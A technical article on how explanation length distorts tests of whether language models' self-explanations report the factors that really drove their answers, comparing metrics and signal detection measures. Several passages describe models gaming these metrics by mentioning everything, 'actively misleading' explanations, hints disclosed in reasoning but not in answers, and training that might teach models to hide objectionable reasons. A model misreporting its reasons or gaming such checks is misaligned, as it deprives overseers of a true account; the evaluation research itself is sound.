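# Separating verbosity from faithfulness in evaluations of model explanations

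## What is a faithful explanation, and how can length be mistaken for it?

A self-explanation is text in which a language model states the reasons for its own answer. A model that turns down a loan application may add that the applicant's income was too low. Users read such text to decide whether to rely on the answer, and some safety researchers hope to scan it for signs of bias or deception. Both uses assume that the stated reasons are the real ones. Evaluators test that assumption, often by checking whether the text names a factor they know swayed the answer. Verbosity, a model's general tendency to say more regardless of what influenced its answer, distorts these tests because a model that writes at length names more factors of every kind. It can look open about its reasons while its readers learn little about which factors mattered.

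A self-explanation may come after the answer or before it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls these orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. Chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, is explain-then-predict, though researchers introduced it mainly because working step by step made answers more accurate. Many people now read it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on that reading.

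### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They worried about a judge in a criminal court who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that is unrelated to how the system made the prediction.

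An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. But it described its method as the one taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation is plausible, and readers could not have discovered from the text alone that it was wrong.

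For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also don't accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

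Readers' confidence is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a user study in which 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read is a lossy approximation of what happened inside the model, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want evaluators to ask how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and task, instead of declaring it faithful or not.

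### Describing the decision and driving it

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties that are both called faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it describes how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depended on the explanation's text. An explanation written after the answer cannot meet that requirement, but it may still describe the decision accurately.

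Researchers test causal faithfulness by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) took chains of thought that never mentioned a hint in the prompt, even though the hint had changed the model's answer. They replaced each chain with three dots and ran the model again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases, the chain of thought had helped produce the answer despite leaving out the hint. Length is mainly a problem when measuring explanatory faithfulness, because evaluators then count what the text mentions.

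### Unfaithful or incomplete

An explanation can fail by giving false reasons or by leaving out true ones. Writing more can add the missing reasons, but it doesn't correct the false ones.

Barez and colleagues set a demanding standard for faithfulness. An explanation must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate, although it need not spell out every internal computation. They call an explanation "actively misleading" when a bias in the prompt drives the answer and the model gives some other justification. They give the lookup-table case a milder label, "lossy, not false". That seems generous, because a reader who wanted to know how the model added 36 and 59 was led to believe something about its method that was at best half true.

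Zaman and Srivastava argue for leniency toward omissions, because a model's computation is spread across many components at once and turning it into a linear account in words means leaving things out. If an omission comes from this compression, further attempts at the same question should sometimes include the missing factor. They drew 128 samples per question from three small models. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model, gemma-3-4b-it, had a chance of nearly 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 samples, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a set of black squares beside an option, extra samples made little difference.

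The flat curves show that resampling alone does not produce mentions of the hint. The steep curve needs careful interpretation, because it can rise even when each sample rarely mentions the hint. If every sample had the same 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. "Incomplete" may be the right diagnosis for such a model, but a user who saw only one sample would still see no mention of the hint 87% of the time.

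### Inferring faithfulness from behaviour

Nobody can yet read a large model's reasons from its internal workings and compare them with its explanation. Evaluators usually treat observable influence as a proxy for the hidden computation instead, as Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. The evaluator asks a question and records the answer, then changes one thing in the question and asks again. If the answer changes, the evaluator attributes this to the edit, which is the only controlled difference between the two prompts, and checks whether the new explanation mentions it. An influential factor is therefore a part of the input that alters the model's answer when it is inserted, removed or changed.

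Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, give an example from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing in a symphony orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that neither relation held. When "blue" was inserted before "suit", it answered that the sentences contradicted each other, which is reasonable. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention colour.

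Siegel and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "joyous" into a sentence about four horses, which sharply shifted Llama 2 70B's prediction about whether the horses were scrawny. The model's explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny." The argument is weak, but it does include the word that changed the prediction.

Evaluators have to measure how much a word influences a model's answer because they cannot reliably guess it. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) inserted "greyish" before "building" in a description of an older man sweeping the ground, a change that a human reader would be unlikely to pick out as important. Before the insertion, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct assigned a 99.8% probability to the text leaving open whether the man was outdoors. Afterward, it assigned a 93.8% probability to his being outdoors.

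Counting mentions can also mislead, because a program that searches for the inserted word will find it in an explanation that merely restates the question. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) uses a stricter measure, the probability that an explanation implies that a concept affected the answer. It compares this probability with the concept's measured effect.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) criticize this whole approach in *From Plausible to Actionable*, pointing out that a model's answer can change when someone deletes a comma, or even when the model runs again on the same input. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit served as a reason. Atanasova and colleagues concede that an edit may change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input, but they hold that the explanation should mention the edit anyway. Parcalabescu and Frank go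 further in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They argue that because these tests use only a model's outputs, they measure whether those outputs agree with one another and leave open whether the explanation matches the underlying process.

Repeated runs partly address the complaint about unstable answers. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection still stands, and it limits what a good result can prove. But many readers care mainly about the behavioural question. A rejected loan applicant, for example, wants to know what would have changed the decision and doesn't need an account of the model's circuits.

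### How length raises a score

Length can raise a faithfulness score in three ways, none of which requires the model to know what influenced it.

Longer explanations mention more factors by chance. If a question contains 50 content words and an explanation repeats ten of them at random, it will include any given influential word 20% of the time. An explanation that repeats 40 will include it 80% of the time. Siegel and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with Llama 2 models on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Most explanations mentioned the inserted word, but they were not much more likely to do so when the word had a large effect on the prediction. The researchers suspected this was because the explanations tended to be wordy and to repeat large portions of the question.

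Longer text also gives a judge (a language model that scores other models' outputs) more places to find an admission. If a judge wrongly detects an admission in one sentence out of a hundred, and its errors are independent, it will credit the model by mistake about 10% of the time over ten sentences and about half the time over 70. Real judges do make errors, and the one Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of hints agreed with their own labels in 80% of cases.

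People also prefer fuller text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of a model's explanations and asked participants how likely its answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Human ratings of explanation quality may well reflect the same preference, and this length bias also affects automated judges.

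The model that writes the most does not always have the highest faithfulness score. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared reasoning models on prompts with planted hints. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains of thought, with a median of 3,818 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but ranked tenth, with a faithfulness rate of 56.9%. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-shortest median, 951 tokens, and the second-highest rate, 84.9%. Because these models differ in much besides length, the comparison cannot show how one model's score would change if it wrote more.

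### Verbosity and transparency

A model may write a long explanation by default or because the prompt calls for it. The fourfold gap in length between OLMo and GPT-OSS on the same kind of test looks like a difference in defaults. Siegel et al. (2025) prompted models to make their explanations anything from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". Examples in a prompt can also affect length. ECQA's human-written explanations justify the right option and refute the wrong ones, so a model that imitates them will also write at length.

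A hard question can also need a longer explanation. Finding the perimeter of a right triangle from its two shorter sides takes several steps, and an explanation that left out the hypotenuse would be worse. When more factors influence an answer, a faithful explanation has to include more. An evaluator who marked down explanations just for being long would therefore penalize some faithful ones.

Transparency here means disclosing what mattered in a form the reader can use. Siegel and colleagues observed in 2024 that an explanation is useful only if it mentions the factors that had an impact and omits those that did not. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that even a faithful explanation may be too technical for the person who has to act on it. It may also appear where that person won't see it. In *Lie to Me*, a rough keyword count found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning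 traces and 0.0% of its final responses. Someone monitoring the traces would consider the model transparent, but a user who saw only the responses would learn nothing about the hint.

### Models V and C

An evaluator tests two hypothetical models on 200 factors, each a single word inserted into a question. For each model, 100 of the insertions change the answer and 100 do not, though the lists may differ because a word that changes one model's answer may not change the other's. The evaluator then counts how many of the inserted words appear in each model's explanations.

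| | Model V | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Influential factors mentioned, out of 100 | 93 | 50 |
| Factors without influence mentioned, out of 100 | 50 | 7 |
| Hit rate | 93% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 7% |

The hit rate, usually called the true positive rate in machine-learning papers, is the share of influential factors that the explanation mentions. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of factors without influence that the explanation mentions. Neither rate depends on how many factors of each kind the test includes.

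An evaluator who looked only at hit rates would put Model V far ahead, because its explanations mentioned nearly all the factors that influenced its answers, while Model C's mentioned half. But a mention from Model C is stronger evidence that a factor was influential. Of its 57 mentions, 50 (88%) were of influential factors, compared with 93 of 143 (65%) for Model V. An omission from Model V is stronger evidence that a factor had no influence, since 12% of the factors it left out had changed an answer, compared with 35% for Model C.

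The total number of mistakes does not show which model is more faithful, because both made 57. Model V missed seven influential factors and mentioned 50 that had no influence, and Model C's counts were the reverse.

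## Which faithfulness tests can a model pass by mentioning everything?

Model V is almost twice as faithful as Model C according to the Counterfactual Test, the simplest published measure, which Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023. But a model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question. Some tests that ask a model to list or black out the important words have the same weakness. Tests based on correlation avoid it, but they tend to give higher scores to terse explanations when few of the inserted words change an answer.

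### The Counterfactual Test

The test compares a model's answers before and after the evaluator inserts a word or short phrase. If the answer stays the same, that insertion isn't scored. If the answer changes, the new explanation counts as unfaithful unless it mentions the inserted text. For example, if inserting "blue" changes the answer, an explanation that leaves out "blue" fails the test.

Atanasova and colleagues inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and also trained a second model, the editor, to find insertions that would change the answer. They tried both methods on T5-base, a small language model that they had trained on human-written explanations. On e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task from which the "blue suit" example comes, random insertions changed the answer of one version of the model for 38.85% of the questions, and its explanations left out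 the insertion in 60.39% of those cases. The editor's insertions changed the answer for 56.70% of the questions, and the explanations left out the insertion in 46.12% of those cases.

Multiplying each pair gives the share of all questions that exposed an unfaithful explanation: 23.46% with random insertions and 26.15% with the editor. The second figure is higher even though the explanations left out fewer of the editor's insertions, because the editor found more insertions that worked. The omission rate among changed answers therefore says more about the explanations. Subtracting it from 100% gives the test's faithfulness score:

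Counterfactual Test score = influential insertions that the explanation mentions ÷ all influential insertions

The hit rate is the fraction of influential insertions that a model's explanations mention. It doesn't count insertions without influence, so a model doesn't lower its score by mentioning them. A model that copies out the entire question as its explanation mentions every influential insertion and scores 100%.

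Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model can pass the insertion test by mentioning everything, but the test remains in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tries 20 insertions per question and treats a lower rate of omissions as higher faithfulness. Under that measure, a round of refinement that only made the explanations longer would count as an improvement.

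A model can also do well on one variant of the test without mentioning the object that was changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that answer questions about photographs, and removes an object from the picture instead of inserting a word. It scores every example and counts a failure only when the answer changes and the explanation omits the object. In a sample of 500 pictures, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 9.4% of the time when the model answered before explaining. At that rate, a model that never mentioned the objects would score about 0.91. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.960 on the full dataset. If its answers changed about as often there, its explanations left out roughly four in ten of the objects that mattered. The paper warns that these scores are close to saturation and reports the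 hit rate separately for this reason.

### Mentions by chance

If an explanation repeats m of a question's n words at random, its expected hit rate and expected false-alarm rate are both m/n, because the words are chosen regardless of their influence.

An explanation is more likely to mention a longer insertion by chance. The editor sometimes inserted phrases such as "so many times", and the test requires an explanation to include at least one of the inserted words. If three of a question's 50 words are insertions and an explanation repeats ten of the 50 at random, the chance that it includes an inserted word is 1 − (40 × 39 × 38)/(50 × 49 × 48), or about 50%. With a single inserted word, the chance would be 20%.

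The words in real explanations aren't random, so m/n only roughly estimates what an uninformed model would score. Siegel and colleagues gave no random baseline for the Counterfactual Test because empty explanations would always fail and verbatim copies would always pass. But an evaluator can use the same model's false-alarm rate as a baseline, by counting how often it mentions insertions that made no difference. Model V has a hit rate of 93% and a baseline of 50%, while Model C has a hit rate of 50% and a baseline of 7%, so both are 43 percentage points above their baselines.

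### Listing and blacking out words

In other tests, the model identifies the important words directly. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes two versions. For feature attribution, the model lists the words it could not answer without, and the evaluator blacks them out. For redaction, the model blacks them out itself. Either way, the evaluator then shows the censored text to the model in a new session, where it may answer "unknown". The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text.

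Neither version limits how many words a model can black out. Madsen and colleagues concede that a model could black out the whole paragraph and pass, though they did not see any model do so. Blacking out only some extra words also helps a model, because each one it removes makes the text harder to classify.

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) fixed the number of words an explanation could name, usually at one, to keep comparisons fair. They counted an explanation as faithful if blacking out the chosen word changed the model's answer. On a sentiment task, Tulu-2 7B, an instruction-following version of Llama 2, passed 12.0% of the time when it had to name one word and 21.6% of the time when it could name any number.

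Some of that increase may reflect better explanations, since several words can matter together when none matters alone, but some may come just from blacking out more text. Blacking out the same number of randomly chosen words would help separate these two effects and give the unrestricted version of the test the baseline it lacks.

### Correlating mentions with influence

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues proposed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), which measures whether explanations mention influential insertions more often than other insertions. The CCT includes the insertions that the older test excludes, and it measures how much each insertion influences the answer. The older test counts an insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% if this changes the top answer, but excludes one that moves it from 1% to 49%.

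The measure of influence is the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's predictions before and after the insertion. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, then

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 when nothing changes and 1 when all the probability moves elsewhere. Inserting "joyous" into the sentence about horses lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%, for a TVD of 0.70.

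The test score is the Pearson correlation between TVD and mention, where mention is 1 if the inserted word appears in the explanation and 0 if it does not. If p is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, the correlation works out as

CCT = √(p(1 − p)) × (mean TVD when mentioned − mean TVD when omitted) ÷ standard deviation of TVD

A score of 0 means that mentions are not linearly correlated with influence. A positive score means that explanations tend to mention an insertion more often when it has more influence.

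When Llama 2 70B answered before explaining, changing the measure changed the ranking of the datasets. In ComVE, one of these datasets, the model has to identify which of two sentences violates common sense.

| Dataset | Counterfactual Test score (hit rate) | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 75.9% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI | 70.7% | 0.411 |
| ComVE | 30.0% | 0.172 |

The wordy ECQA explanations had the highest hit rate and the lowest correlation. On ComVE, the model mentioned far fewer of the influential words, but its mentions were somewhat more selective.

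Many commercial models do not reveal their answer probabilities, which the CCT needs. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a binary version in 2025, the phi-CCT, which records only whether the top answer changed. With two yes-or-no variables, the Pearson correlation becomes the phi coefficient:

φ = (hits × correct omissions − false alarms × misses) ÷ √(mentions × omissions × influential × non-influential)

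Each term is a count of insertions. For Model V, the calculation is (93 × 50 − 50 × 7) ÷ √(143 × 57 × 100 × 100), or about 0.48. For Model C, it is (50 × 93 − 7 × 50) ÷ √(57 × 143 × 100 × 100), also about 0.48. The two models therefore have equal phi-CCT scores on the balanced set of 200 factors, although their Counterfactual Test scores differ by 43 points.

### α-gameability

Siegel and colleagues also formally defined this weakness. A metric is α-gameable on a dataset if some model scores at least α on average, given unlimited data, even though its mentions are statistically independent of influence. That is, seeing a word in the explanation does not change the odds that the word affected the answer.

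The proof that the Counterfactual Test is 1-gameable uses a hypothetical model that picks its answers at random and explains each one by repeating the input. Its answers often change between runs, so the test has cases to score. Its explanations always contain the inserted word, whether or not the answer changed, so mention and influence are independent. The model still gets a hit rate of 1, the highest possible score, on any dataset.

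The proof for the two correlational tests, the CCT and phi-CCT, starts from the definition of covariance. If X is mention and Y is influence, their covariance is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y. These two quantities are equal when X and Y are independent, so the covariance and correlation are both zero. A sample correlation may differ from zero by chance, but its expected value approaches zero as the sample grows. Both tests are therefore at most 0-gameable.

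If a model mentions every insertion, the mention variable never changes, so the formula for correlation divides zero by zero and the score is undefined. Cheah and colleagues treat the score as zero, both for models that mention everything and for models that mention nothing, which seems sensible.

The theorems rule out a high score for a model whose mentions carry no information about influence, but they do not show that the information came from introspection. If odd-looking words change answers more often than ordinary ones, a model could earn a positive correlation by mentioning whatever looks out of place. Siegel and colleagues raise a similar possibility for easy tasks. When there is one natural way to solve a problem, a competent model trained to give humanlike explanations may name the right factor without recounting how it reached its own answer.

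### A comparison across 75 models

Siegel and colleagues tested the metrics on 75 models from 13 families, including 34 pretrained models, which continue a text, and 41 models trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, with 20,000 insertions for each dataset. Inserting random adjectives and adverbs often produces nonsense, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rate the results for naturalness and kept the top 5%. They always took the model's most probable next word so that random variation between runs would not be mistaken for the effect of an insertion.

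The study ran each instruction-following model under 20 prompt conditions. The model explained before or after answering, with or without example explanations written by people. The prompt also told it to be "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive", or didn't mention length. Varying the length instruction while keeping the model fixed lets the study examine verbosity more directly than comparing verbose and terse models would.

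Across these settings, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT (R² = 0.92), compared with 9% for the Counterfactual Test. A model's hit rate was therefore a very poor predictor of whether its mentions tracked influence.

Ignoring the probabilities made little difference because large shifts that left the top answer unchanged were rare. That may not hold for other tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited facts inside models to create pairs of explanations, one faithful and one unfaithful, and checked which one each metric rated as more faithful. They studied six metrics, not including the CCT, and found that continuous scores were generally right more often than binary ones, although they could be sensitive to noise.

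The 92% figure supports using the simpler test in place of the CCT. It is weaker evidence that either test measures faithfulness well, because the two tests share a bias that would also make their results agree.

### When influential insertions are rare

Most random insertions do not change a model's answer. On ComVE, only 1.4% changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, or about 280 out of 20,000. This imbalance affects the phi-CCT even when a model's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and k the number of influential insertions divided by the number without influence, then

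φ = √k × (H − F) ÷ √((kH + F) × (k(1 − H) + 1 − F))

When k is small, F dominates the first bracket under the root, so a few percentage points of false alarms lower the score a great deal, while missed influential words lower it much less.

The formula gives these scores for Models V and C if the share of influential insertions changes and their rates do not:

| Share of insertions with influence | φ, Model V | φ, Model C |
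|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 98.6% | 0.19 | 0.10 |

At 1.4%, the terse model scores nearly twice as high as the talkative one. At 98.6%, the talkative one scores higher. Neither model's behaviour changes between the rows, so an evaluator could determine which model scores higher by choosing the insertions.

Siegel and colleagues saw the bias toward brevity in their results. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct appeared more faithful on both correlational tests when asked for concise explanations than when asked for comprehensive ones. The effect was largest on ComVE, where influential insertions were rarest.

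Length also complicated the comparison of pretrained models with instruction-following models. The pretrained models imitated the human explanations in their prompts. On e-SNLI and ComVE, these were shorter than what the instruction-following models wrote by default, and the pretrained models had lower hit rates and lower false-alarm rates. On ECQA, the human explanations were longer, and both rates were higher. The pretrained models had the best phi-CCT scores on e-SNLI, and the instruction-following models had the best on ECQA. The length of the example explanations may account for much of this difference, though someone who saw only the scores might have attributed it to how the models were trained.

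There is some reason to favor Model C, as the correlation does. Among 10,000 insertions of which 140 had influence, Model V would mention about 130 of the influential words and 4,930 others, so fewer than 3% of its mentions would be informative. Model C would mention 70 influential words and about 690 others, or roughly 9%. A reader looking for the influential words would have less to sift through with Model C. If influential factors are just as rare where people will use the model, this is a legitimate reason to prefer it. But the 1.4% rate of influence comes from inserting random adjectives and adverbs into commonsense sentences, and there is little reason to expect the same rate for the facts in a loan application.

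One remedy is to calculate both rates from all the data and set k to 1 in the formula, which gives the score for a balanced test without discarding any insertions. On ComVE, the hit rate would still be estimated from only the influential insertions, of which there are about 280. Siegel and colleagues instead propose F-AUROC, a score that combines the two rates across different explanation lengths.

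### What the insertions and word searches miss

All the tests in this family depend on correctly deciding which insertions had influence and which ones the explanation mentioned.

The studies by Siegel and colleagues insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so they provide little evidence about how models report other kinds of influence. They can also miss a reason that duplicates another. Suppose a loan application already contains one fact that is enough for rejection, and the evaluator inserts a second. The answer stays the same, so the test classifies the second fact as having no influence, even if the model relied on both. If the explanation mentions both facts, the test counts the mention of the second as a false alarm. This error mainly affects fuller explanations, which may be the more faithful ones in such cases.

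The opposite error occurs when an answer changes for some reason other than the removal of an object. The explanation is then not unfaithful for leaving that object out. As a control, the study of photographs also instructed the image editor to leave the picture's content alone. Qwen3.5-9B still changed its answer 3.6% of the time when it answered first and 8.0% of the time when it reasoned first. With an object removed, the figures were 9.4% and 13.8%. So when the model reasoned first, its answers changed more than half as often in the control as they did when an object was removed.

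The study's main finding is that explanations written after the answer had higher correlations than chains of thought for all eight models on both datasets. On the dataset used for the control, the averages were 0.264 and 0.129, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because the models' answers were less stable after reasoning, which would weaken the correlation regardless of what the chains of thought disclosed.

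Word searches also introduce errors. Siegel and colleagues count a mention if the inserted word, or another form of it, appears anywhere in the explanation. This misses synonyms but counts statements that the word was irrelevant. Their program also accepts the word as part of a longer one, so an inserted "red" would match "inferred". Longer explanations are more likely to contain such accidental matches.

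A language model can look for mentions by meaning instead. Siegel and colleagues tried this and found early results unpromising. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* uses a language model to detect mentions, and a manual check of 141 cases found 92.2% of its decisions correct. The remaining errors distort the score more when few insertions have influence. If a detector had false positive and false negative rates of 7.8%, a perfectly faithful model's measured phi would be 0.84 on a balanced test but only 0.35 if 1.4% of the insertions had influence.

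### Training a model on the score

A metric that is hard to game trivially may still be a poor training target. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could learn to report only adjectives and adverbs accurately, since those are the only words the test inserts. It could also list the influential words without explaining their role. Training that also rewarded human approval might teach the model to be faithful except where people would object to its real reasons, which are the cases that someone checking explanations for bias or deception most needs to see.

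Cheah and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on a reward related to the phi-CCT. An explanation earned 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or omitted a non-influential one, and 0 otherwise. If only 1.4% of insertions were influential, a model could earn the reward 98.6% of the time by never mentioning any. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of influential and non-influential insertions, so that a model that always or never mentioned them would average 0.5.

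After training on random insertions, Llama reached a phi-CCT of 0.536 and Qwen 0.404 on test questions. The models scored higher while writing shorter explanations, which is the opposite of what verbosity would produce. The explanations shortened especially when they did not mention the insertion. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had learned to copy the prompt and found no significant increase in overlap with it when the models correctly mentioned an influential word. They caution that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

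The models could also have improved their scores by changing their answers. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions were influential before training and kept those labels fixed as the models changed. They acknowledge that the trained models' decisions may have shifted to match the old labels, which would raise the correlation without improving disclosure. They did not measure how much this happened, but they propose recalculating influence at every training step to prevent it.

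## How does signal detection theory separate saying more from knowing what mattered?

Models V and C tied on the phi-CCT only because half the factors in their test were influential. Signal detection theory describes each model with two numbers that do not depend on the share of influential factors. Discrimination (d′) measures how well a model's mentions separate influential factors from the rest, and the criterion (c) measures how readily it mentions any factor. Both models have a d′ of about 1.48. Their criteria are −0.74 for V and +0.74 for C, so according to the theory they differ only in how readily they mention factors.

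### Evidence and a threshold

David Green and John Swets gave the theory its standard form in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. A typical experiment asks a listener whether a faint tone is present in noise. A listener who always answers yes will catch every tone, so the number of tones caught is a poor measure of hearing. The theory assumes that the listener gets an amount of evidence that varies from trial to trial, and answers yes when the evidence passes a threshold.

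In a faithfulness test, each factor is a trial, an influential factor is a signal, and a mention is a "yes" response. Influential factors carry more evidence on average than non-influential ones, but the two groups overlap, so a model with a low threshold mentions more factors of both kinds. The model need not contain an actual threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) applies the theory to factual questions and calls the mapping "functional, not literal".

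### Calculating d′ and c

The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows two normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same spread, one for influential factors and one for the rest. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages is c. Evaluators cannot observe the evidence, but they can estimate both numbers from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

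d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion p into a number of standard deviations. A proportion p of the area under a standard normal curve lies to the left of z(p), so z(50%) is 0, z(93%) is about 1.48 and z(7%) is about −1.48.

The formulas follow from a scale on which the average evidence is 0 for factors without influence and d′ for influential factors, with the threshold at t. The false-alarm rate is the area of the lower curve above t, so t = −z(F). The hit rate is the area of the upper curve above t, so t = d′ − z(H). Setting the two expressions for t equal gives the formula for d′, and subtracting the midpoint, d′/2, from t gives the formula for c.

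For Model V, d′ = 1.48 − 0 = 1.48 and c = −½(1.48 + 0) = −0.74. For Model C, d′ = 0 − (−1.48) = 1.48 and c = −½(0 − 1.48) = +0.74. Model V's threshold is at the average for factors without influence, so it mentions half of them. Model C's threshold is at the average for influential factors, so it omits half of them.

A hypothetical Model B, with the same d′ and a threshold at the midpoint, would mention 77% of the influential factors and 23% of the others. It would make 46 mistakes on the 200 factors, while V and C each made 57. A model can thus make fewer mistakes than another without being better at telling which factors mattered.

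Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 100 factors of each kind, the 95% margin of error on d′ is about ±0.45 for V or C.

### Rates of 0 and 1

If a model mentions every influential factor, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) use in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

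H = (hits + 0.5) ÷ (influential factors + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) ÷ (factors without influence + 1)

A model that mentioned all 200 factors would then have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100.5/101 each, giving a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.58. These values are more informative than the phi coefficient, which is undefined for such a model.

The correction can mislead when one kind of insertion far outnumbers the other. Suppose a model copies out every question in a test where 280 of 20,000 insertions are influential, roughly the share for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on ComVE. Its corrected rates are 280.5/281 and 19,720.5/19,721, which give a d′ of about −1.1. The model appears to mention the wrong words, even though its mentions carry no information about which words were influential. Using equal numbers of both kinds of insertion avoids this.

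No correction can recover discrimination from a test that is too easy. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six models word pairs in which either the prompt supplied the second word or the model had to invent it, then asked the model where the word had come from. A model scored a hit when it recognized its own word and a false alarm when it claimed a supplied word as its own.

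In the first experiment, the words were still in view, and every model recognized all of its own words. The correction therefore set H at about 0.997 and z(H) at about 2.75 for every model. With z(H) fixed, the two formulas reduce to d′ = 5.5 + 2c, and both measures depend only on the false-alarm rate. In one condition, Gemma 3 12B correctly identified only 47.9% of the supplied words, but the formula would still give it a d′ of about 2.7, far above that of Models V and C. Ranjan and colleagues warn that these values do not measure discrimination.

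Explanations that repeat nearly the whole question create the same problem. A harder test can help. When the researchers delayed the source question until after a list of word pairs, no model reached the ceiling. Without feedback, most models had a d′ near 0, but Llama 3.3 70B reached about 2.0 on the shorter lists.

### The ROC curve and simpler measures

If a model's threshold falls while its d′ stays the same, its hit rate and false-alarm rate rise together. Plotting H against F at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve:

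H = Φ(z(F) + d′)

Here Φ is the inverse of z and converts standard deviations back into a proportion. Models V, B and C all lie on the curve for d′ = 1.48.

The area under the curve is Φ(d′/√2), or about 0.85 for these models. It is the probability that a randomly chosen influential factor carries more evidence than a randomly chosen non-influential one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect discrimination is 1. This formula assumes two normal distributions with equal spread, because the evaluator has measured only one point on the curve and inferred the rest.

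The difference H − F avoids that assumption but relies on another. It assumes that a model correctly recognizes whether a factor mattered for a share p of the factors, and guesses about the rest by mentioning a share g of them. Then H = p + (1 − p)g and F = (1 − p)g, so H − F = p whatever the value of g. Under this assumption, V and C each recognize 43% of the factors. When guessing, V mentions about 88% of factors and C about 12%.

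| Measure | Model V | Model B | Model C | Talkativeness leaves it unchanged if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 | evidence follows two normal curves with equal spread |
| Area under the fitted curve | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | evidence follows two normal curves with equal spread |
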